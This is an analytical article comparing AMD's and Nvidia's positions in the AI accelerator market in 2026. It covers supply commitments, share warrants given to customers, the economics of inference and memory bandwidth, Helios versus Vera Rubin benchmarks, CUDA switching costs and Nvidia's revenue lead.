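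Su gave her larger figure during a tour that included Taiwan, where she met TSMC and several other suppliers, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*. After the trip, she said AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year and had worked to "secure the wafers, substrates, advanced packaging, memory" and other parts it needed. Substrates are the base layers of chip packages that connect the dies to the circuit board. Much of this supply comes from Taiwan, so the tens of billions may well include money from the $10 billion plan.

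AMD's own forecasts suggest that most of the sum could be normal purchases. Revenue for 2026 will be about $52 billion if the fourth quarter goes as planned, and growth of 80% would take it to about $94 billion in 2027. At a gross margin of 55%, AMD's cost of sales would rise from roughly $23 billion to about $42 billion. Most of that money goes to the companies that make AMD's chips, memory and racks. AMD would therefore spend tens of billions on its supply chain in 2027 even if it didn't build or finance anything there.

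The statement still matters because suppliers are more willing to add capacity when a customer commits to using it, and AMD needs far more capacity than it had in 2026. But Su's figure may overlap with AMD's purchase commitments. A contract for TSMC wafers, for example, could count toward the Taiwan plan, the October figure and the $25.66 billion of commitments if AMD signed it early enough, so adding all three could count the same wafers three times.

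### Shares for customers, and shares in them

AMD also pays for orders with its own shares. It gave OpenAI a warrant in October 2025 and gave Meta one in February 2026. Each warrant gives its holder the right to buy up to 160 million new shares from AMD, about 10% of the company, for one cent each.

The customers' warrants vest, or become usable, in stages. The first stage follows the first gigawatt of accelerators, and later stages follow as the customer's purchases grow to six gigawatts. (The industry measures large orders by the electrical power the chips need.) AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the highest of which is $600. If a customer buys less than planned, it gets fewer shares.

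AMD's shares closed at $466.84 on 2 November, according to EconoTimes. At that price, the 160 million shares Meta could receive would be worth about $75 billion, more than the $60 billion it may spend on AMD's chips over five years. Meta may not meet all the conditions for receiving them, but the discount could become that large if AMD's strategy succeeds. AMD pays nothing in cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost by owning less of the company. If OpenAI and Meta both received their full allocations, today's shareholders would own about 84% of AMD.

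The warrants have an advantage over a discount because they cost shareholders the most when AMD has delivered large orders and its share price has risen. They also give two of the biggest buyers of accelerators a reason to help AMD succeed, for example by adapting their software to its products. But orders won with warrants are weaker evidence that customers would choose AMD's accelerators at the listed price.

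东方财富网 reports that the customer warrants led to a large non-cash adjustment that affects AMD's profit under standard accounting rules but not its headline adjusted profit or free cash flow. Under the standard rules, AMD earned $2.43 billion in the third quarter, about $1.04 billion less than its adjusted profit of $3.47 billion. That difference doesn't measure the cost of the warrants, because adjusted profit also leaves out employees' share awards and the amortization of past acquisitions, which alone came to $1.05 billion in the second quarter.

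AMD also puts money into its customers. It bought $1 billion of Meta's shares in October and has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, Wheatley reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, plans to install up to two gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD has also committed $250 million to the software company Nutanix, according to a headline that accompanies Kovar's article.

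AMD has also agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion and plans to buy Taalas, which designs specialized chips that answer AI requests with little delay. It expects to complete both purchases by the end of 2026. World Labs' chief executive, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist, and AMD intends to use her team's knowledge of AI models to help plan its future chips.

Even without Taalas, these investments and acquisitions come to about $14.5 billion, twelve times AMD's capex in the first half of the year. The sum is larger than AMD's cash and short-term investments at the end of June, although a company can pay for an acquisition with its own shares. The money mainly buys expertise and closer ties with customers, and very little of it will directly increase the number of accelerators AMD can ship in 2026 or 2027.

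### AMD's spending compared with Samsung's

AMD's capital expenditures were about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Samsung invested about fifteen times as much in chip facilities in the same period, at 25.6 trillion won, or roughly $18 billion depending on the exchange rate.

That ratio leaves out research, which makes up most of AMD's investment. AMD spent $6.1 billion on capex and research combined. Samsung spent 53 trillion won, or about $37 billion at the same exchange rate, on chip facilities and company-wide research, which is about six times as much. The comparison is still uneven because Samsung's research includes phones and televisions, while AMD's includes chips for PCs and game consoles.

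The capex comparison also leaves out the machines that TSMC and the memory makers buy to fill AMD's orders. AMD pays for them gradually through wafer and memory prices, so almost all the equipment used to make an MI455X is counted in other companies' capex. AMD's share of that equipment can't be calculated from its accounts, but it must be worth far more than $1.2 billion, given that AMD's cost of sales in the first half was $9.6 billion.

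Samsung's $18 billion also pays for ordinary memory, the Taylor foundry and HBM for Nvidia, so adding the two sums would not give the total spent on challenging Nvidia.

The two companies' spending will also take effect at different times. AMD plans to launch a new rack-scale system every year, so its 2026 research could influence products that go on sale in 2027 or 2028. Samsung's converted memory lines can raise output sooner, but its P5 fab is not due to open until 2028.

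## The view that inference opens the market to Nvidia's rivals

AMD bases its case for its accelerators on inference. At the launch of Helios in July, Lisa Su said the world was for the first time "using more AI compute to run models than to train them" (Jander, 2026, *AMD Highlights Solutions for Agentic AI at Conference*). The argument is that customers have more reason to consider another supplier for inference than for training. Training a new model ties up thousands of accelerators for weeks while researchers keep changing the code, so unfamiliar hardware puts the whole project at risk. A company that serves a finished model runs the same code millions of times. Spending months adapting that code to another chip can be worthwhile if each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) then costs less. Inference also depends heavily on memory, and AMD's newest accelerator has more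 of it than Nvidia's.

Several analysts think AMD's hardware can now compete with Nvidia's. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* puts AMD's Helios level with Nvidia's current rack-scale system. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies called Helios competitive and AMD's first truly rack-scale product, according to GamesBeat's *AMD answers Nvidia’s Vera Rubin with AMD Helios AI platform*. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, points out that AMD caught and then passed Intel in CPUs. He expects an eventual price war in AI systems, which he thinks AMD is willing and able to win. But he writes that AMD may not be taking market share from Nvidia yet, only keeping its own share of a market that is growing very fast.

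### How much computing goes to inference

*The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Su put inference's share at about 40% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, with training making up the rest. These are AMD's own estimates, and AMD benefits if customers and investors believe them. It is also unclear what they measure. Morgan describes them as shares of the accelerator market, which suggests spending, but Su was talking about computing capacity in the speech that Jander quotes. Shares of spending and capacity can differ a lot if companies train on their newest chips and run finished models on older, cheaper ones.

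According to Su's figures, inference used two-thirds as much computing as training in 2024, the same amount in 2025 and one and a half times as much in 2026. If the ratio of inference to training kept growing by half each year, it would pass 2 to 1 in 2027 and 3 to 1 in 2028. Morgan writes that even before the boom in generative AI, forecasters expected the ratio to reach 3 or 4 to 1 eventually.

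Usage figures also suggest that inference is growing fast, although they don't show its share. The research group Exponential View estimated that AI models read and wrote 35 quadrillion tokens in February 2026. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra write in *AgentX* (2026) that agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, now dominates inference traffic. They also write that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April.

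Su said that the computing needed for training had also grown, rising fivefold every year since 2020 with no sign of slowing. Nvidia could therefore sell more accelerators for training each year even as training's share of the total fell.

A shift toward inference also helps a challenger less than one might expect. Suppose the inference and training markets are equal in size, and a rival has 10% of the first and 2% of the second, for an overall share of 6%. If inference then grows to 60% of the total, the rival's overall share rises only to 6.8%. To gain much more, it has to win a larger share of the inference market, which depends on how its products compare with Nvidia's.

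### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, whose tokens are all available at once, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory and use it for thousands of tokens. The chip's arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the parameters again and uses each for only one multiplication and one addition, so it often spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

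For example, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If it uses every parameter for each token, reading a prompt of 32,000 tokens takes about 4.5 quadrillion operations (2 × 70 billion × 32,000). A Helios rack can do at most 1.4 quintillion operations a second at this precision, or about 19.4 quadrillion for each of its 72 MI455X accelerators. One MI455X would therefore need at least 0.23 seconds for the arithmetic but only 0.003 seconds to fetch the parameters once.

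In the writing stage, the time per token is at least the number of bytes the chip must read divided by the number it can read in a second. This gives an upper limit on the speed of a single request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The MI455X reads up to 23.3 terabytes a second, so its limit for this model is 23,300 ÷ 70, or 333 tokens a second. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin, the accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, reads up to 22 terabytes a second, so its limit is 314 tokens a second. AMD's limit is 6% higher, the same as its advantage in bandwidth.

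Operators can exceed this limit by splitting the model across chips that read their parts at the same time. They can also use multi-token prediction, which drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass, so that one reading of the parameters can produce more than one token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the chips have fewer bytes to read.

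Serving many requests together, known as batching, makes the biggest difference because the chip can use each parameter it fetches for every request in the batch. With 100 requests, the MI455X's limit rises from 333 to 33,300 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets up to 333. Each token takes 140 billion operations, which caps the chip at about 139,000 tokens a second, so arithmetic would become the limit only at about 400 requests.

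That calculation leaves out an important cost. For each request, the chip stores the results of processing the text so far, in what engineers call a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. Requests share the model's parameters, but each generally needs its own cache, and the chip has to read that cache for every token it adds. For a batch of B requests, the limit becomes:

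total tokens per second ≤ B × memory bandwidth ÷ (parameter bytes + B × cache bytes per request)

As the batch grows, the caches make up a growing share of the data read, and each user's answer arrives more slowly. Operators must therefore choose between speed for each user and total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treats this as the basic trade-off in every inference system.

### What larger memory buys

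The MI455X has 432 gigabytes of memory and Rubin has 288. The table applies the formula above to both chips, assuming that each request to the 70-gigabyte model needs a 2-gigabyte cache.

| | Requests at once | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, memory full | 109 | 76 | 8,330 |
| MI455X, memory full | 181 | 54 | 9,760 |
| MI455X at Rubin's speed per user | 117 | 77 | 8,970 |

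The MI455X has 50% more memory than Rubin but can hold 66% more requests, because the model takes up the same space on both chips. Its total output is only 17% higher, though, and each user waits longer for every token because the chip has to read the extra memory each time. To match Rubin's speed per user, the operator would have to leave almost 130 gigabytes empty, which would reduce AMD's advantage in output to 8%.

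So the extra capacity helps most when users can accept slower answers, as with an agent that works in the background. It also helps when an agent stops to wait for a search or a program to finish, as agents often do. The chip doesn't need to read the agent's cache during the pause, but if the operator deletes the cache to make room, the chip has to process the whole text again when the agent resumes. In the agentic coding traffic that Quilici and colleagues use as a benchmark, caches cover more than 95% of the model's input text. AMD presents Helios's memory as a way to serve many agents at once. But operators can move idle caches to cheaper memory outside the accelerator, which reduces the value of having more HBM.

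Larger memory also lets fewer chips hold a big model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. It would fit on two MI455X chips but need three Rubins. The difference matters less in a full rack, because Vera Rubin (20.7 terabytes) and Helios (31.1 terabytes) both have plenty of room for the model.

AMD doesn't expect every customer to want so much memory. In November it added the MI450X, which has less memory but keeps Helios's throughput, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) puts the MI450X's capacity at 288 gigabytes, the same as Rubin's. A customer who chooses it gives up AMD's clearest hardware advantage, perhaps because HBM is scarce and expensive.

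### Helios and AMD's claims for it

The main advance in Helios is the number of accelerators that work closely together. It links 72, whereas AMD's previous systems linked 8 MI355X accelerators, according to *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). This matters for mixtures of experts because operators spread the experts over many chips, which must exchange data for every token. StorageReview notes that for two generations Nvidia's NVLink was the only way to get top performance from such models. Helios now matches the newest NVLink at 3.6 terabytes a second per accelerator. Between racks, it provides 2,400 gigabits a second per accelerator, compared with Rubin's 1,600. Nvidia keeps a clear lead in the connection between CPUs and accelerators.

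The two companies' figures for peak computing speed are hard to compare. AMD (2026) rates Helios at 2.9 exaflops (quintillion operations a second) in the 4-bit format FP4, and claims a 15% lead over Nvidia. But that lead is per accelerator, and Nvidia is ahead on the published figures per rack, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*. The number of accelerators can't explain the difference, because both systems have 72. AMD probably used a lower figure for Nvidia. Its footnotes refer to Nvidia's rating for "dense" calculations, and a 15% lead implies about 35 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second) per Rubin chip, whereas Hart gives 50 petaflops, or 3.6 exaflops per rack.

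Customers care more about output than about peak arithmetic. On the August earnings call, Su said that Helios delivers up to 15% more throughput than the competition at the same rack power and up to 30% more tokens per dollar, "across a broad range of inferencing workloads" (AMD's transcript). But AMD bases the 30% figure on an estimate for only one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. AMD estimated the throughput and projected the hourly prices of both companies' accelerators from market conditions.

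The comparison depends heavily on the assumed price. If a Helios rack produced 15% more tokens than a Vera Rubin rack, it would also have to cost about 12% less to deliver 30% more tokens per dollar. Nvidia could remove that price advantage by lowering its own prices. TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* calls the 30% figure "directional" until someone benchmarks the systems in production.

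### Independent tests in 2026

Most of the independent results concern AMD's previous accelerator, the MI355X. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs an open benchmark, InferenceX, on more than 1,000 chips. On 24 August it added AgentX, an agentic coding test. At the time, it expected its first Vera Rubin results that month and results for the MI455X and Google's in-house accelerator, the TPU, later in the year. Quilici and colleagues reported that Nvidia did very well on many leading models and AMD did well on some.

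SemiAnalysis' cost estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the comparison depends on the kind of service. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* compares the MI355X with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, an older rack with 72 accelerators, at three speeds per user, with costs in dollars per million tokens.

| Speed for each user | GB200 NVL72 cost | Requests at once | MI355X cost | Requests at once |
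|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 0.010 | about 192 | 0.054 | about 30 |
| Middle | 0.067 | about 19 | 0.092 | about 7 |
| Fastest | 0.120 | about 6 | 0.127 | about 5 |

Nvidia's system was cheaper at all three speeds. The MI355X cost only 6% more at the fastest speed, but more than five times as much at the slowest, where large batches make tokens cheapest. A likely reason is that the Nvidia system links 72 accelerators, while AMD's links only 8. Helios removes that disadvantage, so these results probably understate what AMD can now offer. Batching also strongly affects cost. On the same Nvidia system, the cost of a token rose twelvefold as simultaneous requests fell from about 192 to 6.

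Nvidia and AMD have both used SemiAnalysis' data to support their case. In March, Nvidia cited it to show that its GB300 NVL72, the successor to the GB200, produced tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of its older Hopper generation, and that competitors' costs fell in between. AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) replied that the MI355X often matched or beat the GB300 when both ran in the same mode.

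MLPerf is the industry's best-known set of AI benchmarks. Companies run its tests on their own systems under common rules, and the consortium MLCommons publishes the results. In the September results, a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X accelerators came first on the model DeepSeek-R1, both when all requests were available from the start and when they arrived over time, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288 accelerators, so AMD used 78% more chips. The result therefore shows that AMD's accelerators can work together in large numbers, but not that each chip was faster.

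Comparisons between systems of similar size are more useful. Nvidia's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, among systems with 8 and with 72 accelerators. AMD was faster than the GB200 on the older Llama 2 70B. The same round included the first results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026). With 72 accelerators, Vera Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300, so AMD had come close to matching a generation that Nvidia was already replacing.

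There is less evidence on the MI455X. According to xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud*, AMD found it 4 to 34 times faster than its predecessor on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, with the largest gains at high speeds per user. That isn't direct evidence of how it compares with Nvidia's chips. In late November, Hart reported an MLPerf result of 21,333 tokens a second per MI455X on DeepSeek-R1, and wrote that AMD claimed this was up to 30% better than Vera Rubin. If MLCommons confirms the result, it would be the first real support for AMD's claims. Hart's article isn't reliable enough on its own, since it also describes an "MI400X flagship" with 640 gigabytes of memory, a chip that isn't in AMD's launch announcement.

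Software improvements can quickly overturn any of these rankings. AMD (2026) reported in June that its engineers had made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on the MI355X in less than a month. The model had therefore run very badly on AMD's hardware at first, a serious drawback for a cloud company that wants to offer new models on the day they come out. Software improvements sped up Nvidia's results by up to 1.6 times between the last two MLPerf rounds.

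### Orders, options and installed racks

AMD's deals for Helios differ in size and in how far they have progressed.

| Customer | Largest amount announced | Plans and progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 gigawatts | First racks running; more planned throughout 2027 |
| Meta | 6 gigawatts | First racks running; still testing early systems in November |
| Anthropic | 2 gigawatts | First racks running; first gigawatt to begin in the first half of 2027 |
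| Microsoft | No figure given | First racks running; plans to use Helios "at scale" for inference |

The gigawatt figures are maximums. According to AMD (2026), the announcement of the July launch, Anthropic's deal covers "up to" 2 gigawatts, with no stated minimum. AMD's share warrants give OpenAI and Meta a strong reason to keep buying, but they aren't evidence that either company has to. SemiAnalysis calculates that if OpenAI and Meta earn all those shares, their cost per token on Helios becomes practically negative. Their orders are therefore little evidence about whether Helios is cheaper than Vera Rubin for a customer who pays the full price. Microsoft's order might be better evidence, since AMD's announcement mentions no shares for Microsoft, but it gives no quantity either.

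The three ceilings add up to 14 gigawatts. An analyst on the November earnings call mentioned that AMD and its customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, about a fifth of that total. Su replied that AMD knew which data centers the accelerators would go to and had planned the land and power with its customers, Kovar reports. The 3-gigawatt figure is therefore firmer than the 14, but it is still a plan. At an assumed 250 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, 3 gigawatts would mean about 12,000 racks and 864,000 accelerators in one year.

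AMD hasn't published how many racks are now running. Su said in November that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had quickly brought their "first Helios racks" online and were running their latest models on them. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Meta was testing early systems. AMD's third-quarter AI revenue, including MI355X sales, was below $4.3 billion. Together, these reports and figures suggest that the number of installed racks was still small.

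Helios shipped when AMD said it would. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had predicted that manufacturing delays would limit AMD to engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026, with mass production and the first tokens for real users only by the second quarter of 2027. AMD vice president Anush Elangovan called this wrong and said AMD was on target for the second half of 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. In July, Su promised shipments by the end of September. AMD later reported shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter, and *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the first Helios shipments that brought in revenue.

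SemiAnalysis was therefore too pessimistic about the first racks, unless all of them are still running tests. Its forecast for mass production is harder to judge. AMD expects deliveries to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, so AMD's results for that quarter will be a better test of it than the first shipments.

### The hyperscalers' own chips

Much of the argument for AMD applies even more strongly to chips that large AI companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU. If a company runs the same few models at enormous scale, it can build a chip around them and leave out functions it doesn't need. It can adapt its own software and doesn't have to support thousands of outside developers. It also avoids paying AMD's or Nvidia's profit margin.

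Two of AMD's largest announced customers are moving toward custom accelerators. Meta is a Broadcom customer for them, and OpenAI is preparing its first systems with an accelerator of its own. AMD will supply the EPYC CPUs that run alongside OpenAI's chips, Kovar reports. AMD therefore earns something even when a customer chooses its own accelerator, though much less than it would from selling a complete Helios rack.

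Custom chips have drawbacks as well. A company has to commit to a design long before it knows which models it will run, so a chip designed closely around today's models may be poorly suited to later ones. Only a few companies use enough accelerators to justify the expense. Smaller cloud providers that have chosen Helios, such as Vultr and TensorWave, rent computers to many customers with different needs, so a general-purpose accelerator suits them better. Morgan writes that demand for AI computing exceeded supply in 2026, so a hyperscaler could use all its own chips and still buy from AMD.

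AMD is also preparing for a market in which general-purpose accelerators don't handle all inference. It plans to combine Helios with chips from Cerebras, an American company whose wafer-sized processors produce output with very little delay. Its purchase of Taalas would give it specialized inference chips of its own.

Morgan expects Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers' own chips eventually to hold about a third of the market each, as he says Intel, AMD and Arm-based designs now do in CPUs. That would be a huge gain for AMD. For now, though, there is stronger evidence that inference helps Nvidia's rivals in general than that it helps AMD in particular, because AMD's largest inference customers also have reasons to build their own chips and have received shares or investment from AMD.

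## The view that Nvidia will keep its lead

Nvidia's lead in accelerators is so large that AMD could double its sales in 2027 and gain less than half a percentage point of market share. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That was at least 25 times AMD's AI revenue, which was below $4.3 billion in its third quarter, which ended about a month earlier. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew by $18.6 billion from the previous quarter, more than four times AMD's quarterly AI revenue.

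### What one point of market share would take

AMD's accelerator revenue was about $2.8 billion in the second quarter, according to Visible Alpha's figures. Nvidia's data center revenue was $89 billion in its closest matching quarter, which ended on 26 July, according to FactSet's transcript of the August call, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). If the two companies were the whole market, AMD would have had about 3% of it. That somewhat understates AMD's share of accelerator revenue, because Nvidia's total includes CPUs and networking equipment. Counting Google's TPU and other custom chips would lower both companies' shares.

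AMD's sales have to grow as fast as the market just to keep that 3%. To gain a point, it needs:

new revenue = (current share + 0.01) × current market × (1 + market growth)

Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. At that rate, the combined Nvidia and AMD market would grow from $91.8 billion a quarter to about $161 billion, and a 4% share would be worth $6.5 billion. To reach that share, AMD would have to increase its accelerator sales by $3.7 billion a quarter, or 132%. Of that increase, $2.1 billion would only preserve its current share.

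AMD's own forecasts are higher than that. They imply at least $75 billion of data-center revenue in 2027, and if accelerators bring in half, AMD will sell about $38 billion of them. Nvidia's total revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, including its forecast for the last quarter. Growth of 75% would raise that to $741 billion, with about $689 billion from data centers if their share of revenue stays the same. AMD would then have a little over 5% of the two-company market, about two points more than now, after a very good year for AMD.

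AMD may already be growing faster. Nvidia forecasts $130 billion of revenue for the quarter that ends in January, 12% more than the previous quarter, but TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes that the quarter has an extra week. Nvidia's weekly revenue would therefore rise only about 4%, while AMD forecasts 27% growth for its fourth quarter. Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious, though. In August it forecast $108 billion for the quarter in which its revenue was $115.8 billion.

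### Measures that disagree

Revenue share makes Nvidia look more dominant than other measures do, because Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. A company that designs its own accelerator avoids paying that markup. In this hypothetical market, Nvidia and the makers of custom chips each ship 100 accelerators.

| | Nvidia's chip | Custom chip | Nvidia's share of the market |
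|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators shipped | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| HBM in each | 200 GB | 150 GB | 57% |
| Computing speed of each | 10 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 67% |
| Price of each | $40,000 | $10,000 | 80% |

Revenue best shows who can pay for the next generation of chips. Computing capacity better shows where AI models run, although peak speeds are hard to compare. Unit counts are the least useful measure, since one large accelerator can do the work of several small ones.

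Nvidia's share of HBM demand, the measure that matters most to memory makers, is falling. TrendForce put it at 66% in 2025 and 58% in 2026. Morgan Stanley projects 37.3% for 2027, but the three figures probably don't belong in one series. If they did, total HBM demand would have to grow by 55% in 2027 just for Nvidia's purchases to stay level, and by 172% for them to grow by 75%, like Nvidia's revenue. The required growth would be somewhere between the two, because some of Nvidia's revenue growth will come from higher prices and from products without HBM, but memory makers would struggle to achieve anything near 172% in a year.

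The two firms' shares may differ because one measures gigabytes and the other money, and HBM4 costs more than older types. The firms may also count memory at different times, one when a customer buys it and the other when the finished accelerator ships. TrendForce's two figures are better evidence of a trend because they come from one firm, and they show a drop of eight points. That drop doesn't mean Nvidia's rivals gained eight points of sales. The MI455X has 50% more HBM than Rubin, so AMD's share of memory demand can grow faster than its share of accelerators. KB Securities' similar figure of 35% for 2027 covers only Samsung's HBM shipments.

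### The cost of leaving CUDA

An accelerator runs small programs called kernels, each doing one job, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Nvidia's customers have spent almost two decades writing kernels in CUDA, and Nvidia supplies large libraries of ready-made ones. Many developers never write kernels themselves because they use PyTorch, a free framework that calls suitable kernels for whichever chip is present. These developers can often move to AMD's ROCm with few changes.

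When a kernel is missing or slow on the new chip, engineers have to translate it, check that its results match the original's, and tune it to the new chip's memory and caches. Tuning can take the longest, but it can make a very large difference, as when AMD sped up DeepSeek V4 a hundredfold.

Whether moving off CUDA saves money depends mostly on how much the customer spends on computing. If the move costs $5 million and cuts the computing bill by 20%, a company that spends $1 billion a year recovers the cost in about nine days, while one that spends $2 million needs more than twelve years. CUDA should therefore help Nvidia most in keeping smaller customers, who also can't afford to design their own chips.

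Those customers are a large part of Nvidia's business. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, divides the latest data-center revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The second group's spending almost tripled in a year. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive as of August, said that such customers don't buy custom chips and "really need an entire factory platform built for them". But the group isn't fully separate from the hyperscalers, because part of its growth comes from hyperscalers renting extra capacity from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in accelerators.

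The hyperscalers are the customers most able to leave Nvidia, but they haven't left. Nvidia's revenue from them rose by 23% between July and October, while revenue from everyone else rose by 19%. Nvidia had expected revenue from everyone else to grow faster. Amazon, which makes its own accelerators, has agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

AMD replies that ROCm has improved and that coding agents can now port software. Kernels suit coding agents because an agent can check a new version's results against the original's and measure its speed. But the DeepSeek figure comes from AMD, and there is little independent evidence of lower costs. SemiAnalysis' tests show that many popular models run on AMD's chips, some of them well, but not how much engineering that took. A customer's account of two similar ports, one done before coding agents and one after, would be far more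 convincing.

Nvidia plans to raise prices for the quarter that begins in early 2027, which would be hard if most customers could easily switch to other suppliers. This is indirect evidence that switching is still difficult, but it is weak during a shortage, when customers may pay more simply because nobody else can supply enough.

The same agents that make porting to AMD's chips cheaper can also move software to Google's TPU or to a company's own accelerator, and Nvidia's engineers can use them to improve CUDA. Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, where it could encourage developers to tune new models for its chips first.

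### Racks, networks and a new system every year

Nvidia accounts for a larger share of the cost of each data center than it used to. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that a gigawatt of computing could bring Nvidia about $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt data center at about $30 billion five years ago and $60 billion in 2026. By these rough figures, Nvidia's share has grown from 60% to 67%.

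Customers accept this partly because thousands of accelerators have to work together, and one slow switch can leave many of them idle. Nvidia designs and tests the chips, CPUs, links and switches as one system, and Vera Rubin is its third generation of racks with 72 accelerators. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). AMD's whole AI business brought in less than a quarter of that.

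AMD has largely caught up with Nvidia in rack and network specifications, but it lacks experience with complete systems. Nvidia's improvement between two generations suggests that this disadvantage could shrink quickly.

Nvidia has also prepared for customers who want its racks without its accelerators. Its NVLink Fusion product connects custom chips to Nvidia's rack-scale platform, and Nvidia is working on this with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. Nvidia can therefore earn money from a data center even when it doesn't supply the accelerators, the most valuable part of the order.

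Nvidia's yearly product cycle makes it harder to catch up. The company plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, so a rival that designs a product to match Nvidia's current system may have to compete with its successor, as AMD's MI355X did. But AMD also plans a new rack every year, and it has narrowed the gap between Nvidia's release dates and its own. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in August, and AMD shipped its first Helios racks by the end of September.

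Nvidia's claims for each generation need as much caution as AMD's. Kress said Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra, at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token. In the MLPerf results from September, Vera Rubin was 95% faster with the same number of accelerators. The first comparison is per megawatt and the second is per chip, but a gap this wide suggests that Nvidia chose a very favorable workload. Nvidia's position in training looks more secure. According to TechPowerUp's reprint of the November results, it won every MLPerf training benchmark.

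### Flexible chips and inference products

On the August call, an analyst asked Huang why Nvidia invests in OpenAI when OpenAI is developing a rival chip, Jalapeño, that OpenAI reportedly considers better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips do inference for a single cloud or service, whereas Nvidia's can prepare data, train models and run them in any data center. An owner who no longer needs Nvidia's machines for one job can use them for another or rent them out. This lowers the risk of a $60 billion investment and makes lenders more willing to finance it.

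A specialized chip may well be cheaper than a flexible one for steady, predictable inference traffic. OpenAI seems to want both kinds. Its existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, twice the maximum it may buy from AMD.

Nvidia now sells specialized inference hardware too. Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of language processing units, or LPUs, based on technology from Groq, an inference-chip company that partnered with Nvidia in 2025. An LPU keeps a model's parameters in very fast memory on the processor rather than in HBM beside it. This eases the memory bottleneck that slows a model as it generates its answer. But on-chip memory is small, so a large model needs many LPUs.

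Operators can attach Groq racks to Vera Rubin systems and use them for services where customers pay extra for speed. Nvidia says Groq 3 LPX generated almost four times as many tokens a second as the next best product on a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Huang acknowledged that the Groq racks have much lower total output and a higher cost per token, and he expected the "vast majority" of data centers to use only Vera Rubin. Groq therefore mainly protects Nvidia against competition from makers of very fast chips. AMD's plans for Cerebras' processors and Taalas serve a similar purpose.

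Nvidia's Vera CPU threatens AMD more directly. AI agents use CPUs to run searches and other programs between calls to a model. Kress said demand for Nvidia's server CPUs was about $20 billion, without giving a period, and expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. CPUs still bring AMD more data-center revenue than accelerators, and their profits help fund its accelerator research. AMD forecasts that its own server CPU sales will double in 2027, which suggests the market has room for both companies, at least while demand is growing this fast.

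### Supply that Nvidia has already reserved

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion in August to $390 billion in November, according to secwatch.observer. The increase alone was more than four times AMD's total purchase commitments of $25.66 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Memory accounted for $160 billion of Nvidia's August total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

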